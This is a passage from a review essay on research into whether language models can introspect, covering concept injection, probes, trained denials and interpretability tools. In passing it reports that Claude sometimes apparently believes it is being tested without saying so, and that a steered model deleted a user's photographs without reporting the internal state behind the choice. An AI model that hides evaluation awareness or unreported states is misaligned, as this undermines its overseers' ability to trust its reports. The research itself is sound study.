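A model that reliably detects something unusual may not be detecting a change to its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection were also the only unusual ones. Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial, which they call "gaslight", that is unusual but has no injection. The prompt begins by telling the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

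They first gave models the same two options Lindsey had used, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B gave very few false alarms on ordinary sham trials and detected a fair number of injections. Llama did much better than Claude had. But both models also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials. This alone isn't a serious mistake, because the models had no way to say that the prompt was the strange part.

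Singh and colleagues then added that option as a third choice. Llama still did little better than chance, and mostly answered that someone had altered its activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. Changing the wording didn't help any model that had passed the easier test.

This is good evidence that success on the two-option test doesn't depend on recognising an injection as such, but it is less clear what else it shows. The sentence about being obsessed was in the prompt, so a capable model could have identified the gaslight trials by reading it, without any introspection. Models that fail to do so may not understand the task, or may favour one option regardless of what happened. Singh and colleagues mention such a preference as a possible explanation for some of the results.

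Singh and colleagues also point out that noticing a state and knowing where it came from are separate abilities. People often notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or remembered it. They therefore don't conclude that the models can't introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two kinds of trial apart. Lindsey's experiment with sentences doesn't resolve their objection, because Claude only had to repeat the text and name a word, and never had to say whether the text or the word was responsible for anything unusual.

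### The injected vector as the source of the right answer

Lindsey usually left the injection on while the model answered, so once a reply reached "the injected thought is about", a vector for "bread" could directly produce the next word. Sridharan calls this concept leakage. The rule that a model must claim a detection before naming the concept protects the claim from leakage, but the name could still come from it.

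Lederman and Mahowald tested this by turning off the injection just before Qwen started to answer. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but for injections in the middle or late layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often than when the injection stayed on. Many of its right answers for those layers had therefore depended on the vector being active while it answered.

For injections in earlier layers, turning the vector off made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. The right word must then have come from the altered activations earlier in the conversation, which were still available through attention. A researcher replying to Sridharan argued that introspection is the only plausible explanation when a model names a concept under these conditions. But the altered activations could also make a word more likely without the model recognising anything, much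 as a mention of bread in the prompt would. Lederman and Mahowald similarly distinguish between a concept that still has effects and one that the model has recognised.

How strictly researchers grade the answers also affects the results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) found no effect when a reply had to both detect the injection and name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model could sometimes do both. They instructed their grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to be extremely lenient in judging whether a guess was right, and they noticed that it was sometimes too generous. In the test without the injection, they searched the replies for the exact word instead.

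### Asking which sentence or how strong

Hahami and colleagues also gave forced-choice questions like those used with blindsight patients to Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose "yes" answers had been uninformative. They showed it ten numbered sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They repeated this with the injection in each of the other nine, so that a bias toward a particular number or sentence couldn't raise the score.

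The model was right 88% of the time with a moderate injection in layer 2 and 65% of the time with one in layer 4. For injections after layer 8, its accuracy fell to chance, which was 10%.

In a second test, Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. The model was right 83% of the time when the concept was injected in layer 3 at strengths of 3 and 7, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate when the strengths were closer together, as one would expect if its answer depended on the size of the change. For injections in layer 15 or later, it did no better than chance.

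These results show that the model's answers can depend on an injection's location and strength. Neither a general push towards yes nor a general loss of certainty explains either effect. The yes/no test had therefore missed information that the model could use.

It is less clear whether using this information amounts to introspection. In the first few layers, a model's activations are still close to the representations of individual words. Adding "trumpets" to the activations for a sentence in these layers may therefore have much the same effect as inserting an out-of-place word in the text, and the model could find the sentence in the same way. Singh and colleagues identified this ambiguity. Lindsey's best results came from much deeper in the network, where the small model failed these tests.

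An injection may also draw attention to a sentence, so that the model favours its number in reply to any question. Researchers could test this by keeping the injection and asking an unrelated question, such as which sentence is the longest, much as a yes-or-no test can include asking whether the Earth is flat. If the model still chose the altered sentence, its success at finding the injected thought would be much weaker evidence that it notices changes to its internal state.

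### Trained denials and tests that only the companies can run

Developers often train models to deny that they have thoughts or feelings, which makes a model's "no" hard to interpret. These denials also depend on the format of the conversation. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, with and without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking. The models wrote more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" with the template, and more phrases such as "I feel" without it.

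In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controlled these disclaimers. Adding the direction made a model without the template write disclaimers as if the template were there, and removing the direction reduced the disclaimers. A random direction of the same size had little effect.

In concept injection experiments, a model trained to deny having thoughts may say no even when it has information about a change, which would hide successful detections. The same training could also explain the lack of false alarms, because a model that always denies having thoughts will say no on every sham trial, whether or not it can detect anything. If an injection disrupts the denial, the model will say yes, and the result will look like detection.

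Factual questions can't rule out the second possibility, that the injection disrupts a trained denial, because models aren't trained to deny facts such as the shape of the Earth. Lederman and Mahowald's question about having hands is a better control, since it concerns an experience that models normally deny. Qwen answered yes to that question 29% of the time, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. It would also fit with Claude's public versions having lower false alarm rates than some helpful-only ones. But Opus 4.1 also named the right concept, which a disrupted denial wouldn't explain unless the injected vector contributed too.

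*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It was published in December by Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how their accuracy related to denials of mental states, and tested how much of the apparent success could have other explanations.

Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy" and concludes that much of what looks like metacognitive access can be explained without introspection, which generally weakens the case for such access. This judgement rests partly on a starting assumption that current training methods shouldn't be expected to produce introspection. Someone who thought training was likely to produce it could accept the same results and remain more optimistic. Shiller agrees that a definite answer isn't yet possible.

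Outsiders can't test the models most likely to have the ability, because adding a vector to a model's activations requires access to its internals, and the leading companies don't give the public this access to their best models. Singh and colleagues had to use open models for this reason. Shiller argues that, since ordinary explanations account for so much of open models' behaviour, researchers inside the companies now have to show that their own models are different. Lindsey ran the Claude experiments before Sonnet 4.5 was released, so they don't cover later models. Anthropic's researchers could repeat them with the newer controls, including logits for unrelated questions, questions about another model, and gaslight prompts.

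## Internal states that measurements find and reports omit

When a model says it detects no injected thought, its activations may still carry a trace of the injection, or the trace may be gone. Researchers can check this in open models by comparing the activations with the self-report. Several did so in 2026, and some of their results resemble blindsight, in which people respond to visual stimuli they report not seeing.

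The resemblance to blindsight is closer if the model itself can use the information it doesn't report. The patient GY used his unreported vision whenever he guessed. When a probe recovers an injected concept from a model's activations, a researcher can use that information, but the result doesn't show that the model can.

### Injections that the model denies

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking whether the model had detected an injected thought. They had written the model's reply in that exchange, so it contained no odd words for the model to notice. The model could detect the concept only from the altered activations at those earlier positions. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the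 probability that the next word would be "yes".

With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The team then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how attention makes earlier activations available to later computation. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

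The document appears to have increased the model's sensitivity, not just its readiness to say yes. If we treat the probabilities as hit and false alarm rates, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.13 without the document and 2.15 with it. At the higher sensitivity, a model with a false alarm rate of 0.2% would still detect 23% of injections, far more than the 0.3% detected without the document. These figures assume bell curves of equal spread, which is doubtful for rates so close to zero, but a stricter threshold for saying yes seems unlikely to explain the original denials on its own.

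In logit lens readings, the gap in the probability of yes between injection and sham trials appeared at about layer 48 of 64. It was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approached 100% on injection trials, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to suppress such answers, but they did not test this.

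The model also retained some information about the injected concept. The team showed it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and measured which number it favoured. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The document raised the measured information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. Under that prompt, the model favoured the right number at layer 62 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

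The prompts that gave the best identification left yes/no detection at chance. This is similar to blindsight, where a forced choice brings out information that a yes/no question misses. However, the blindsight patient GY gave his guesses aloud, while the researchers read the model's choice from a layer just before the output, and the information declined after that layer.

The document may have helped for some reason other than its accuracy. With the same document, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct denials) was 84% when the prompt falsely said that researchers had retrained the model's weights, and 70% when the prompt's description was true. The model also reached 84% when the team added meaningless filler text and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". An injected concept may well be salient, so the model could answer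 that question without detecting any interference. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

The control questions also don't rule out Sridharan's explanation, a general loss of certainty. Injection barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it changed the probability of yes by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the probability changed more on those questions than on the one about injection. A loss of certainty can't explain how the model could identify the right concept, but the mere persistence of that concept in the activations could. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the model monitors itself.

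### A constant "no" with varying confidence

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) looked for unreported information in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's activations while it processed an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Two of the models supplied most of the data, 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials. Their answers distinguished altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

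A result this close to chance could mean that the test was too weak, so Ferrara calculated the largest advantage over chance that the data would still allow. It was below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. That bound covers sampling error but not scoring decisions. Ferrara had dropped replies that the program couldn't read, and counting them as reports of no change moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.12. Neither figure suggests that the models could detect the changes.

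The activations still differed between altered and sham trials. A probe on the altered layer distinguished them with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B. Probes a few layers later made no errors on 48 new examples in either model.

Qwen2.5-7B answered no on every trial with a usable answer, so its AUROC was exactly 0.500. But Ferrara also asked the model how confident it was, and its confidence tended to be lower when its activations had been altered. Confidence gave an AUROC of 0.647, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5, so it carried some information about the alteration even though the model never said yes. The patient SL also acknowledged more awareness on a graded scale.

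This drop in confidence may have occurred because the altered activations made the model less sure of any answer, including answers that had nothing to do with its own processing. The AUROC of 0.647 comes from a comparison with sham trials, which can't rule out this explanation. A better comparison would use random changes that disrupt the model's output equally, and would also measure its confidence on unrelated questions.

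The alterations did not represent any concept, which may have made them especially hard to report. In Lindsey's experiments, too, Claude Opus 4.1 rarely detected random vectors. Ferrara found that the information was decodable, and a trace of it may have reached the confidence rating. But Ferrara did not find that the models used the information to make better choices, so the resemblance to blindsight is weaker here.

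### A state that changes choices but not reports

In a second study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open models. This direction separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and painless bodily sensations. Ferrara added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models did neutral tasks. The models then had to say whether they had noticed pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

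The added direction changed what the models wrote, so they might have inferred the state from their own answers. As a control, Ferrara gave each model the same altered text without adding the direction to its activations. Ferrara tested 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength on the two smaller models, with 120 tasks in each. In 106 combinations, whenever the model named the right emotion with the direction present, it also named it from the text alone. The other two combinations had one exception each. Qwen2.5-32B did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials, half of them after fine-tuning that removed its trained denials of feeling.

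Yet a probe at the last position before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. Probes given only the text reached 58% to 77%.

The state also affected behaviour. In one test, the model chose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. In another, the alternative was a switch that did nothing. Qwen2.5-32B, without the extra fine-tuning, deleted the photographs at these rates:

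| Direction added | Alternative: lamp | Alternative: switch that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Pain | 80.2% | 56.2% |
| Sadness | 29.2% | 55.9% |
| Fear | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Random | 22.5% | 18.8% |

Pain had a distinctive effect only when the alternative was the lamp. A random direction also produced some deletions, so part of the effect may be general disruption. In a related test that described deleting the photographs as bringing relief, the model deleted them 92% of the time when it read about the delete button first and 16% when it read about it second. Ferrara used both button orders in the lamp test, so a preference for the first button can't explain the difference between pain and sadness there.

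In the relief tests, Ferrara also asked Qwen2.5-32B about its state after each choice. With the pain direction, the model made 373 harmful choices and never reported pain. This is the closest match to blindsight among these studies, because the model did not report information that was present and affected its behaviour.

But the smaller models differed from GY, who revealed what he had seen when he had to choose between two answers. When Ferrara removed the option of answering "nothing" and made them choose between two states, the pain direction did not make them choose pain more often. A high criterion for saying that something has changed can't explain this result. The models were more like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who did not name the real influence on their choice.

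Ferrara also kept the direction active while the model read the question and replied. At roughly the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Qwen2.5-7B described itself as worthless, but it wrote in the same despairing way when asked about a neutral passage set in a kitchen, so its words can't count as a report about itself. Other emotions showed up more clearly in the reports. At the higher strength, Qwen2.5-32B named injected fear in 15.8% of reports about itself and never when judging someone else's passage.

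### Words that a model can recognise but not produce

A report can also omit stored knowledge. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they would recognise it and may know its first letter. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar state in language models by giving six open models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese, with 21 attempts at each word.

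For example, when given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. When the researchers said this was wrong and asked whether it knew the word, it answered no. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order they tried. It also produced the word in all 20 attempts when they told it the first letter was "u", but in none of another 20 attempts without the hint.

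Across all the English words that models had failed to produce and that the recognition test could classify, giving the models the correct first letter raised their success rate from 11.2% to 61.6%. Giving them a wrong letter lowered it. In Chinese, giving them the first character raised the rate from 4.5% to 34.3%.

A denial followed by a correct forced choice resembles blindsight, but the choice alone is weak evidence that the model knew the word, because models can sometimes work out which option fits a definition. When Xia and colleagues removed the right answer, the models picked a plausible substitute 28% to 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The first-letter result is stronger evidence because the model has to produce the word. But the experiments don't fully rule out that the model does this by searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter.

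Models' claims to have a word on the tip of the tongue were a poor guide to whether they could recognise a word they had failed to produce. On the English definitions, Gemma 3 27B made 4 such claims and Mistral 7B made 1,468. The number of words a model could recognise but not produce varied much less, from 132 to 521 across the 14 models compared. Four of these models also answered the tip-of-the-tongue question immediately after failing to produce a word, in both languages. Their odds of claiming the state were about the same for words they could recognise as for words they couldn't (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.75 to 1.50). In signal detection terms, the models differed greatly in bias and showed no clear sensitivity.

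Xia and colleagues also asked the models, before any attempt, how confident they were that they could pick the word out of four options. These ratings predicted whether the model would produce the word no better than chance. That test is somewhat unfair, because the question was about recognition, not production. But ratings from a version designed to use more of the scale also failed to predict recognition among the words that models couldn't produce, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.56.

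Signals computed from the models did predict whether they would produce a word. These included a probe on the activations and the probability of the token "Yes" when researchers asked the recognition question in yes/no form. The signals' AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The models appear to contain knowledge that their ratings don't reflect.

For each word, Xia and colleagues also found that the average failure rate of the other five models predicted the sixth model's failures better than any probe did. The other models' failures are predictive only because some words are hard for most models, and a probe, like a confidence rating, may be detecting that shared difficulty. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model represents its own inability to find a word.

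The comparison also doesn't show that the probe detects only difficulty. The average draws on 105 attempts at the word by other models, while the probe uses a single pass through one model. A more direct test would check whether, among words equally hard for the other models, the probe still predicts which ones this model will miss. Xia and colleagues treat the probe as a practical warning of failure, not as evidence of self-knowledge.

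### Numeric ratings and the moods they describe

So far, models' self-reports have contained less information than their activations. Models' ratings of their own mood once seemed more informative, but *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reaches a much more sceptical conclusion than an earlier version of the same paper.

The earlier version used 40 conversations between Llama 3.2 3B and another model that played the user. After each of ten turns, the researchers asked Llama to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. It mostly gave the same few digits, so they calculated an average weighted by the probability of each digit. If 7 has a probability of 0.6 and 8 has 0.4, the rating is 7.4. They compared these ratings with the readings of probes applied to the reply before the question. The rank correlation was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsiveness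 and 0.40 for focus. For interest, it was already 0.55 on the first turn, so the two measures weren't simply rising together over time.

The revised study covered eight models, including that one, with 100 conversations each. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from before the question. Averaged over models, a rise of one standard deviation in a probe score went with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating. For happiness, interest and focus, the ratings rose over the conversation while the probe scores fell. The researchers had also changed how they built the probes and analysed the results, so adding models may not be the only reason for the difference.

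The relationship was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, when Martorell and Bianchi read the probe after the question, at the token where the answer starts. But the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply. Asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as much. Reporting an emotion can also change it in people.

The model could have based its rating on its state before the question, but the results suggest that it mostly did not.

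Steering a model along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and mood. The ratings therefore depend on something inside the model, but often not on the mood they name. The rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, about the 8 expected from choosing among the four probes at random. Another test found a slight preference for the right probe, mainly for happiness. Ratings also changed little when the question was about the user's mood instead of the model's, so they may partly reflect the tone of the conversation. Unlike a person with blindsight, the model readily reports the state, but its report is a poor measure of it.

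### What a probe can establish

Ferrara alters a model's activations, so the alteration is the ground truth and the probe is needed only to show that information about it survives. Martorell and Bianchi compare a rating with an interest probe, which serves as the ground truth. If the probe measures something other than interest, a disagreement between the two doesn't show that the rating is wrong.

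They built the probe from replies that the model wrote under instructions to act either bored or interested. To check it, they steered the model along the probe's direction and had another model judge which of two replies seemed more interested. They also told the model to sound interested and checked whether the probe score rose. The probes generally passed both tests, but a probe that detected only interested-sounding writing would pass them too, and such writing needn't reflect any lasting state of the model.

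"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the state that the pain direction represents. Ferrara built another version of the direction from sentences about other people's pain, and it pointed in much the same direction as the original (cosines of 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical). Sentences about one's own pain did produce a response about twice as strong, so the direction represents more than the topic of pain. But when Ferrara steered Llama with it, the model wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" and never mentioned physical pain. If the name is wrong, a model could be right not to choose "pain", but that wouldn't explain why the models so often said that nothing had changed.

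High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information, either. At Llama's last layer, a probe identified which of several states Ferrara had added with 99.5% accuracy. Yet when Ferrara added the pain direction only at the position where the answer begins, the model chose pain in at most 5 of 60 trials. A probe can use any consistent difference between two sets of activations, including differences that don't affect the answer. A simple probe may also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a state is absent.

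### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in sentences instead of scoring one property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use two modified copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

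The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, it is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description isn't necessarily true just because the activation can be rebuilt from it accurately. In their hypothetical example, a description says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the description's score.

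Their example is hypothetical, but some of Anthropic's own results suggest the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims on a related subject helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, so a claim can be useful without being true. All of these claims were about the text the model had read, whereas a self-report usually describes what the model is doing with it. The rate of made-up details also stayed flat during training.

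Interventions provide a better check. In one experiment, according to a description, Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Anthropic advises users to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld consider this advice sensible where other methods exist.

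Experiments on choice blindness show why an independent record matters. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. The explanations sounded normal, so the experimenters could tell they were wrong only from the record of the original choice.

For some states, researchers have no such record. Descriptions from the autoencoders suggest that Claude sometimes believes it is being tested without saying so. As expected, this measure falls when researchers make a test more realistic and rises when they make it less realistic. But it would change the same way if the underlying state only registered that a prompt looked artificial. The tool that writes the descriptions is also a copy of the model, and it first learned the task from summaries written by Claude.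 A description may therefore agree with the model's self-report because the same training shaped the wording of both.

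## How reports are produced and what training changes

Tracing the computation between a model's internal state and its report can show whether the report depends on the state. Researchers have also trained models to report their states, and must then determine whether a trained model's reports depend on its states or only repeat what it learned to say about them.

### How an injection changes the answer

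In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how injecting a concept leads a model to report an injection. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, and followed Lindsey's protocol with 500 concepts. When they injected a concept in layer 37 at their usual strength, the model reported an injection about 39% of the time, and it never reported one when no concept had been injected.

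They used a readable stand-in for parts of the model, built from features, as did the researchers who traced Haiku's addition. Some features in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards answering "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection, and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Other features, called evidence carriers, are most common in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to changes in one direction. Some carriers relate to the injected concept, such as geological terms for "granite", and others to interjections in informal text. Hundreds of thousands of carriers together suppress the gates, and no small group of them is essential.

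To check this account, the team reset the most influential gates to their values from a run without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into sham trials, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Features that push towards "yes" had no comparable effect. The model's reports therefore depend on the injection through a route inside the model, as grounding requires.

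A single direction that means "yes" can't explain all of the model's reports of injected concepts. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, injected the difference between their vectors, and then injected the same difference reversed. In 23.3% of pairs the model reported an injection both times. If the difference only pushed the model towards "yes", reversing it should have pushed the model towards "no".

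Sridharan's explanation, that any disturbance weakens whichever answer the model favours, is harder to rule out. Many of the gates are also active when the model gives negative answers to ordinary questions, so an injection that reduces their activity might weaken a "no" to any question. Measuring the same gates while the model answers questions about the shape of the Earth would help settle this.

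### The default "no" and what it hides

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of sham trials and about 40% of real ones, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. Checkpoints of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, show that this changes with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. The model still gave many false alarms after the earlier stage in which it imitates example dialogues, but almost none after direct preference optimisation.

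Macar and colleagues then ran short versions of this training themselves, starting from the checkpoint that had only imitated dialogues.

| Training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Pairs of better and worse answers | +14.4 points |
| The same pairs, labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same pairs, labels reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating the better answers only | −13.5 |

Geiping describes the preference data as unrelated to injection, so the model probably did not learn a stock reply about injected thoughts. It seems to have learned in training to answer "no" firmly by default, but some injections change that answer, so departures from the default depend on the model's state.

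The default also keeps the model from reporting injections it can detect. When Macar and colleagues weakened an internal direction linked to refusal, detection of a milder injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate of both detecting an injection and naming the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

The rise in detection may come mostly from a change of criterion rather than a large gain in sensitivity. After training, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8. Its value before training depends on the false alarm rate at that point, which was too low to measure. If that rate was 0.1%, d′ was already about 1.8, and training only made the model more likely to say yes. If it was 1%, d′ was 1.1, and sensitivity did improve.

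Training can improve detection further. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added to the activations in the same way on every trial, to make the model answer correctly on 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. Because the trained vector was fixed, it couldn't carry information about which trials had an injection, so the model must have got that from its own altered activations. The training made the model report more readily, and the model can't have recalled the answers, because it had not trained on those concepts. The rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, though the injected concept vector may have supplied many of the names directly. Macar and colleagues cite a similar result by Rivera and Africa, whose fine-tuned models detected injections of unfamiliar concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy.

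### Whether to report, and what

Macar and colleagues relied on a stand-in for the model and a second model to grade the replies. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids both by examining the model's own attention heads, which move information between positions, and by giving the model a fixed list of answers. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with that token's label or "none". They take the answer from the logits at the first output position, before the model has written anything it could use as evidence.

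| Model | Correct position (injection trials) | Correct "none" (sham trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The table averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and the labels mattered a lot. With digits in shuffled order, Llama gave the right answer on only 13.3% of sham trials. The scores would probably be lower for concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

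When Hahami and colleagues had a small model find an injected sentence, the injection might have worked like an out-of-place word. Here the researchers tested that possibility by writing the concept's name into the text instead of injecting it, and accuracy was low. Accuracy was below chance when they injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, so a large disturbance isn't enough for accurate detection either.

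The team found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that affect whether it reports a position. Resetting their outputs to the values from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often. Copying their outputs from an injection trial into a sham trial made it report a position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to another candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

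They also combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the router outputs. But when the gate heads had their uninjected values, supplying the router outputs did not fully restore the position reports. A model can therefore have information about the right position and still answer "none", much as the patient GY denied seeing targets he could locate. For this narrow task, there is strong evidence that the reports are grounded. However, the heads could produce them without representing the injection as a change in the model itself.

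### Which representations are available for report

Injected concepts are an artificial case. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the ordinary representations that a model can put into words. They argue, based mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that these representations are a small part of what the model represents, and that the model also reasons with them. They compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

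Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes now or later:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts. norm rescales the result, and W_U then converts it into logits. The logit lens is the same calculation without J_ℓ. The Jacobian lens also gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. An activation's "J-space" component is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

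In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby". They then split full concept vectors, made in the same way as Lindsey's, into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

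This result is partly unsurprising because the lens uses directions chosen for their effect on words, so the remainder should have little effect on words. The same directions also carry intermediate steps of reasoning, which is a more informative finding. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and later "seven".

What enters the J-space depends on the task. When the model had to continue a story set in the past, it wrote in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared as it read the same story. The model used the information both times, but the information was available to report only when the question was about it.

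A report from the J-space can also be wrong about the process that drives behaviour. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which a model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Its report relied on one representation of the language, while another guided its writing. Dehaene and Naccache see a similar split between how models add and how they say they add.

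In the same commentary, researchers at Eleos AI accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but want more evidence that these form a single workspace. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and considers the lens a useful but imperfect approximation.

One experiment comes closer to finding a representation of the model's own state. Gurnee and colleagues told models not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before post-training. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. These words may represent the model's failure to suppress the concept, but the researchers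 note that the instruction alone could have produced them. A better test would compare trials on which suppression failed with trials on which it succeeded.

### Training on questions with checkable answers

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can verify. If the models learned to answer honestly in general, they might also answer honestly when nobody can verify the answer, such as when asked whether they have experiences. As Geiping points out, the verifiable questions include trivia, such as which company made the model. A model can answer those by recalling a fact it learned, without examining its internal states.

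Researchers can test in three ways whether a model is recalling a trained answer or reading its internal state. They can ask about held-out states, which never appeared in the training on reports, so the model has no answer to recall. They can change the model's weights so that the right answer changes, as Binder and colleagues did with GPT-4o, then ask again without training it on new reports. A memorised answer would stay the same. Or they can ablate (remove) the state or the parts of the model that carry it, which should eliminate accurate reports of that state but leave unrelated answers intact.

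Tests that use held-out states, weight changes or ablations are not decisive on their own. A model might guess a held-out state from general knowledge. Changing the weights might alter the report through a path that doesn't involve the state being reported, a problem called causal bypassing. An ablation can also damage the model's ability to answer instead of the information behind the answer.

### Asking for preferences instilled at random

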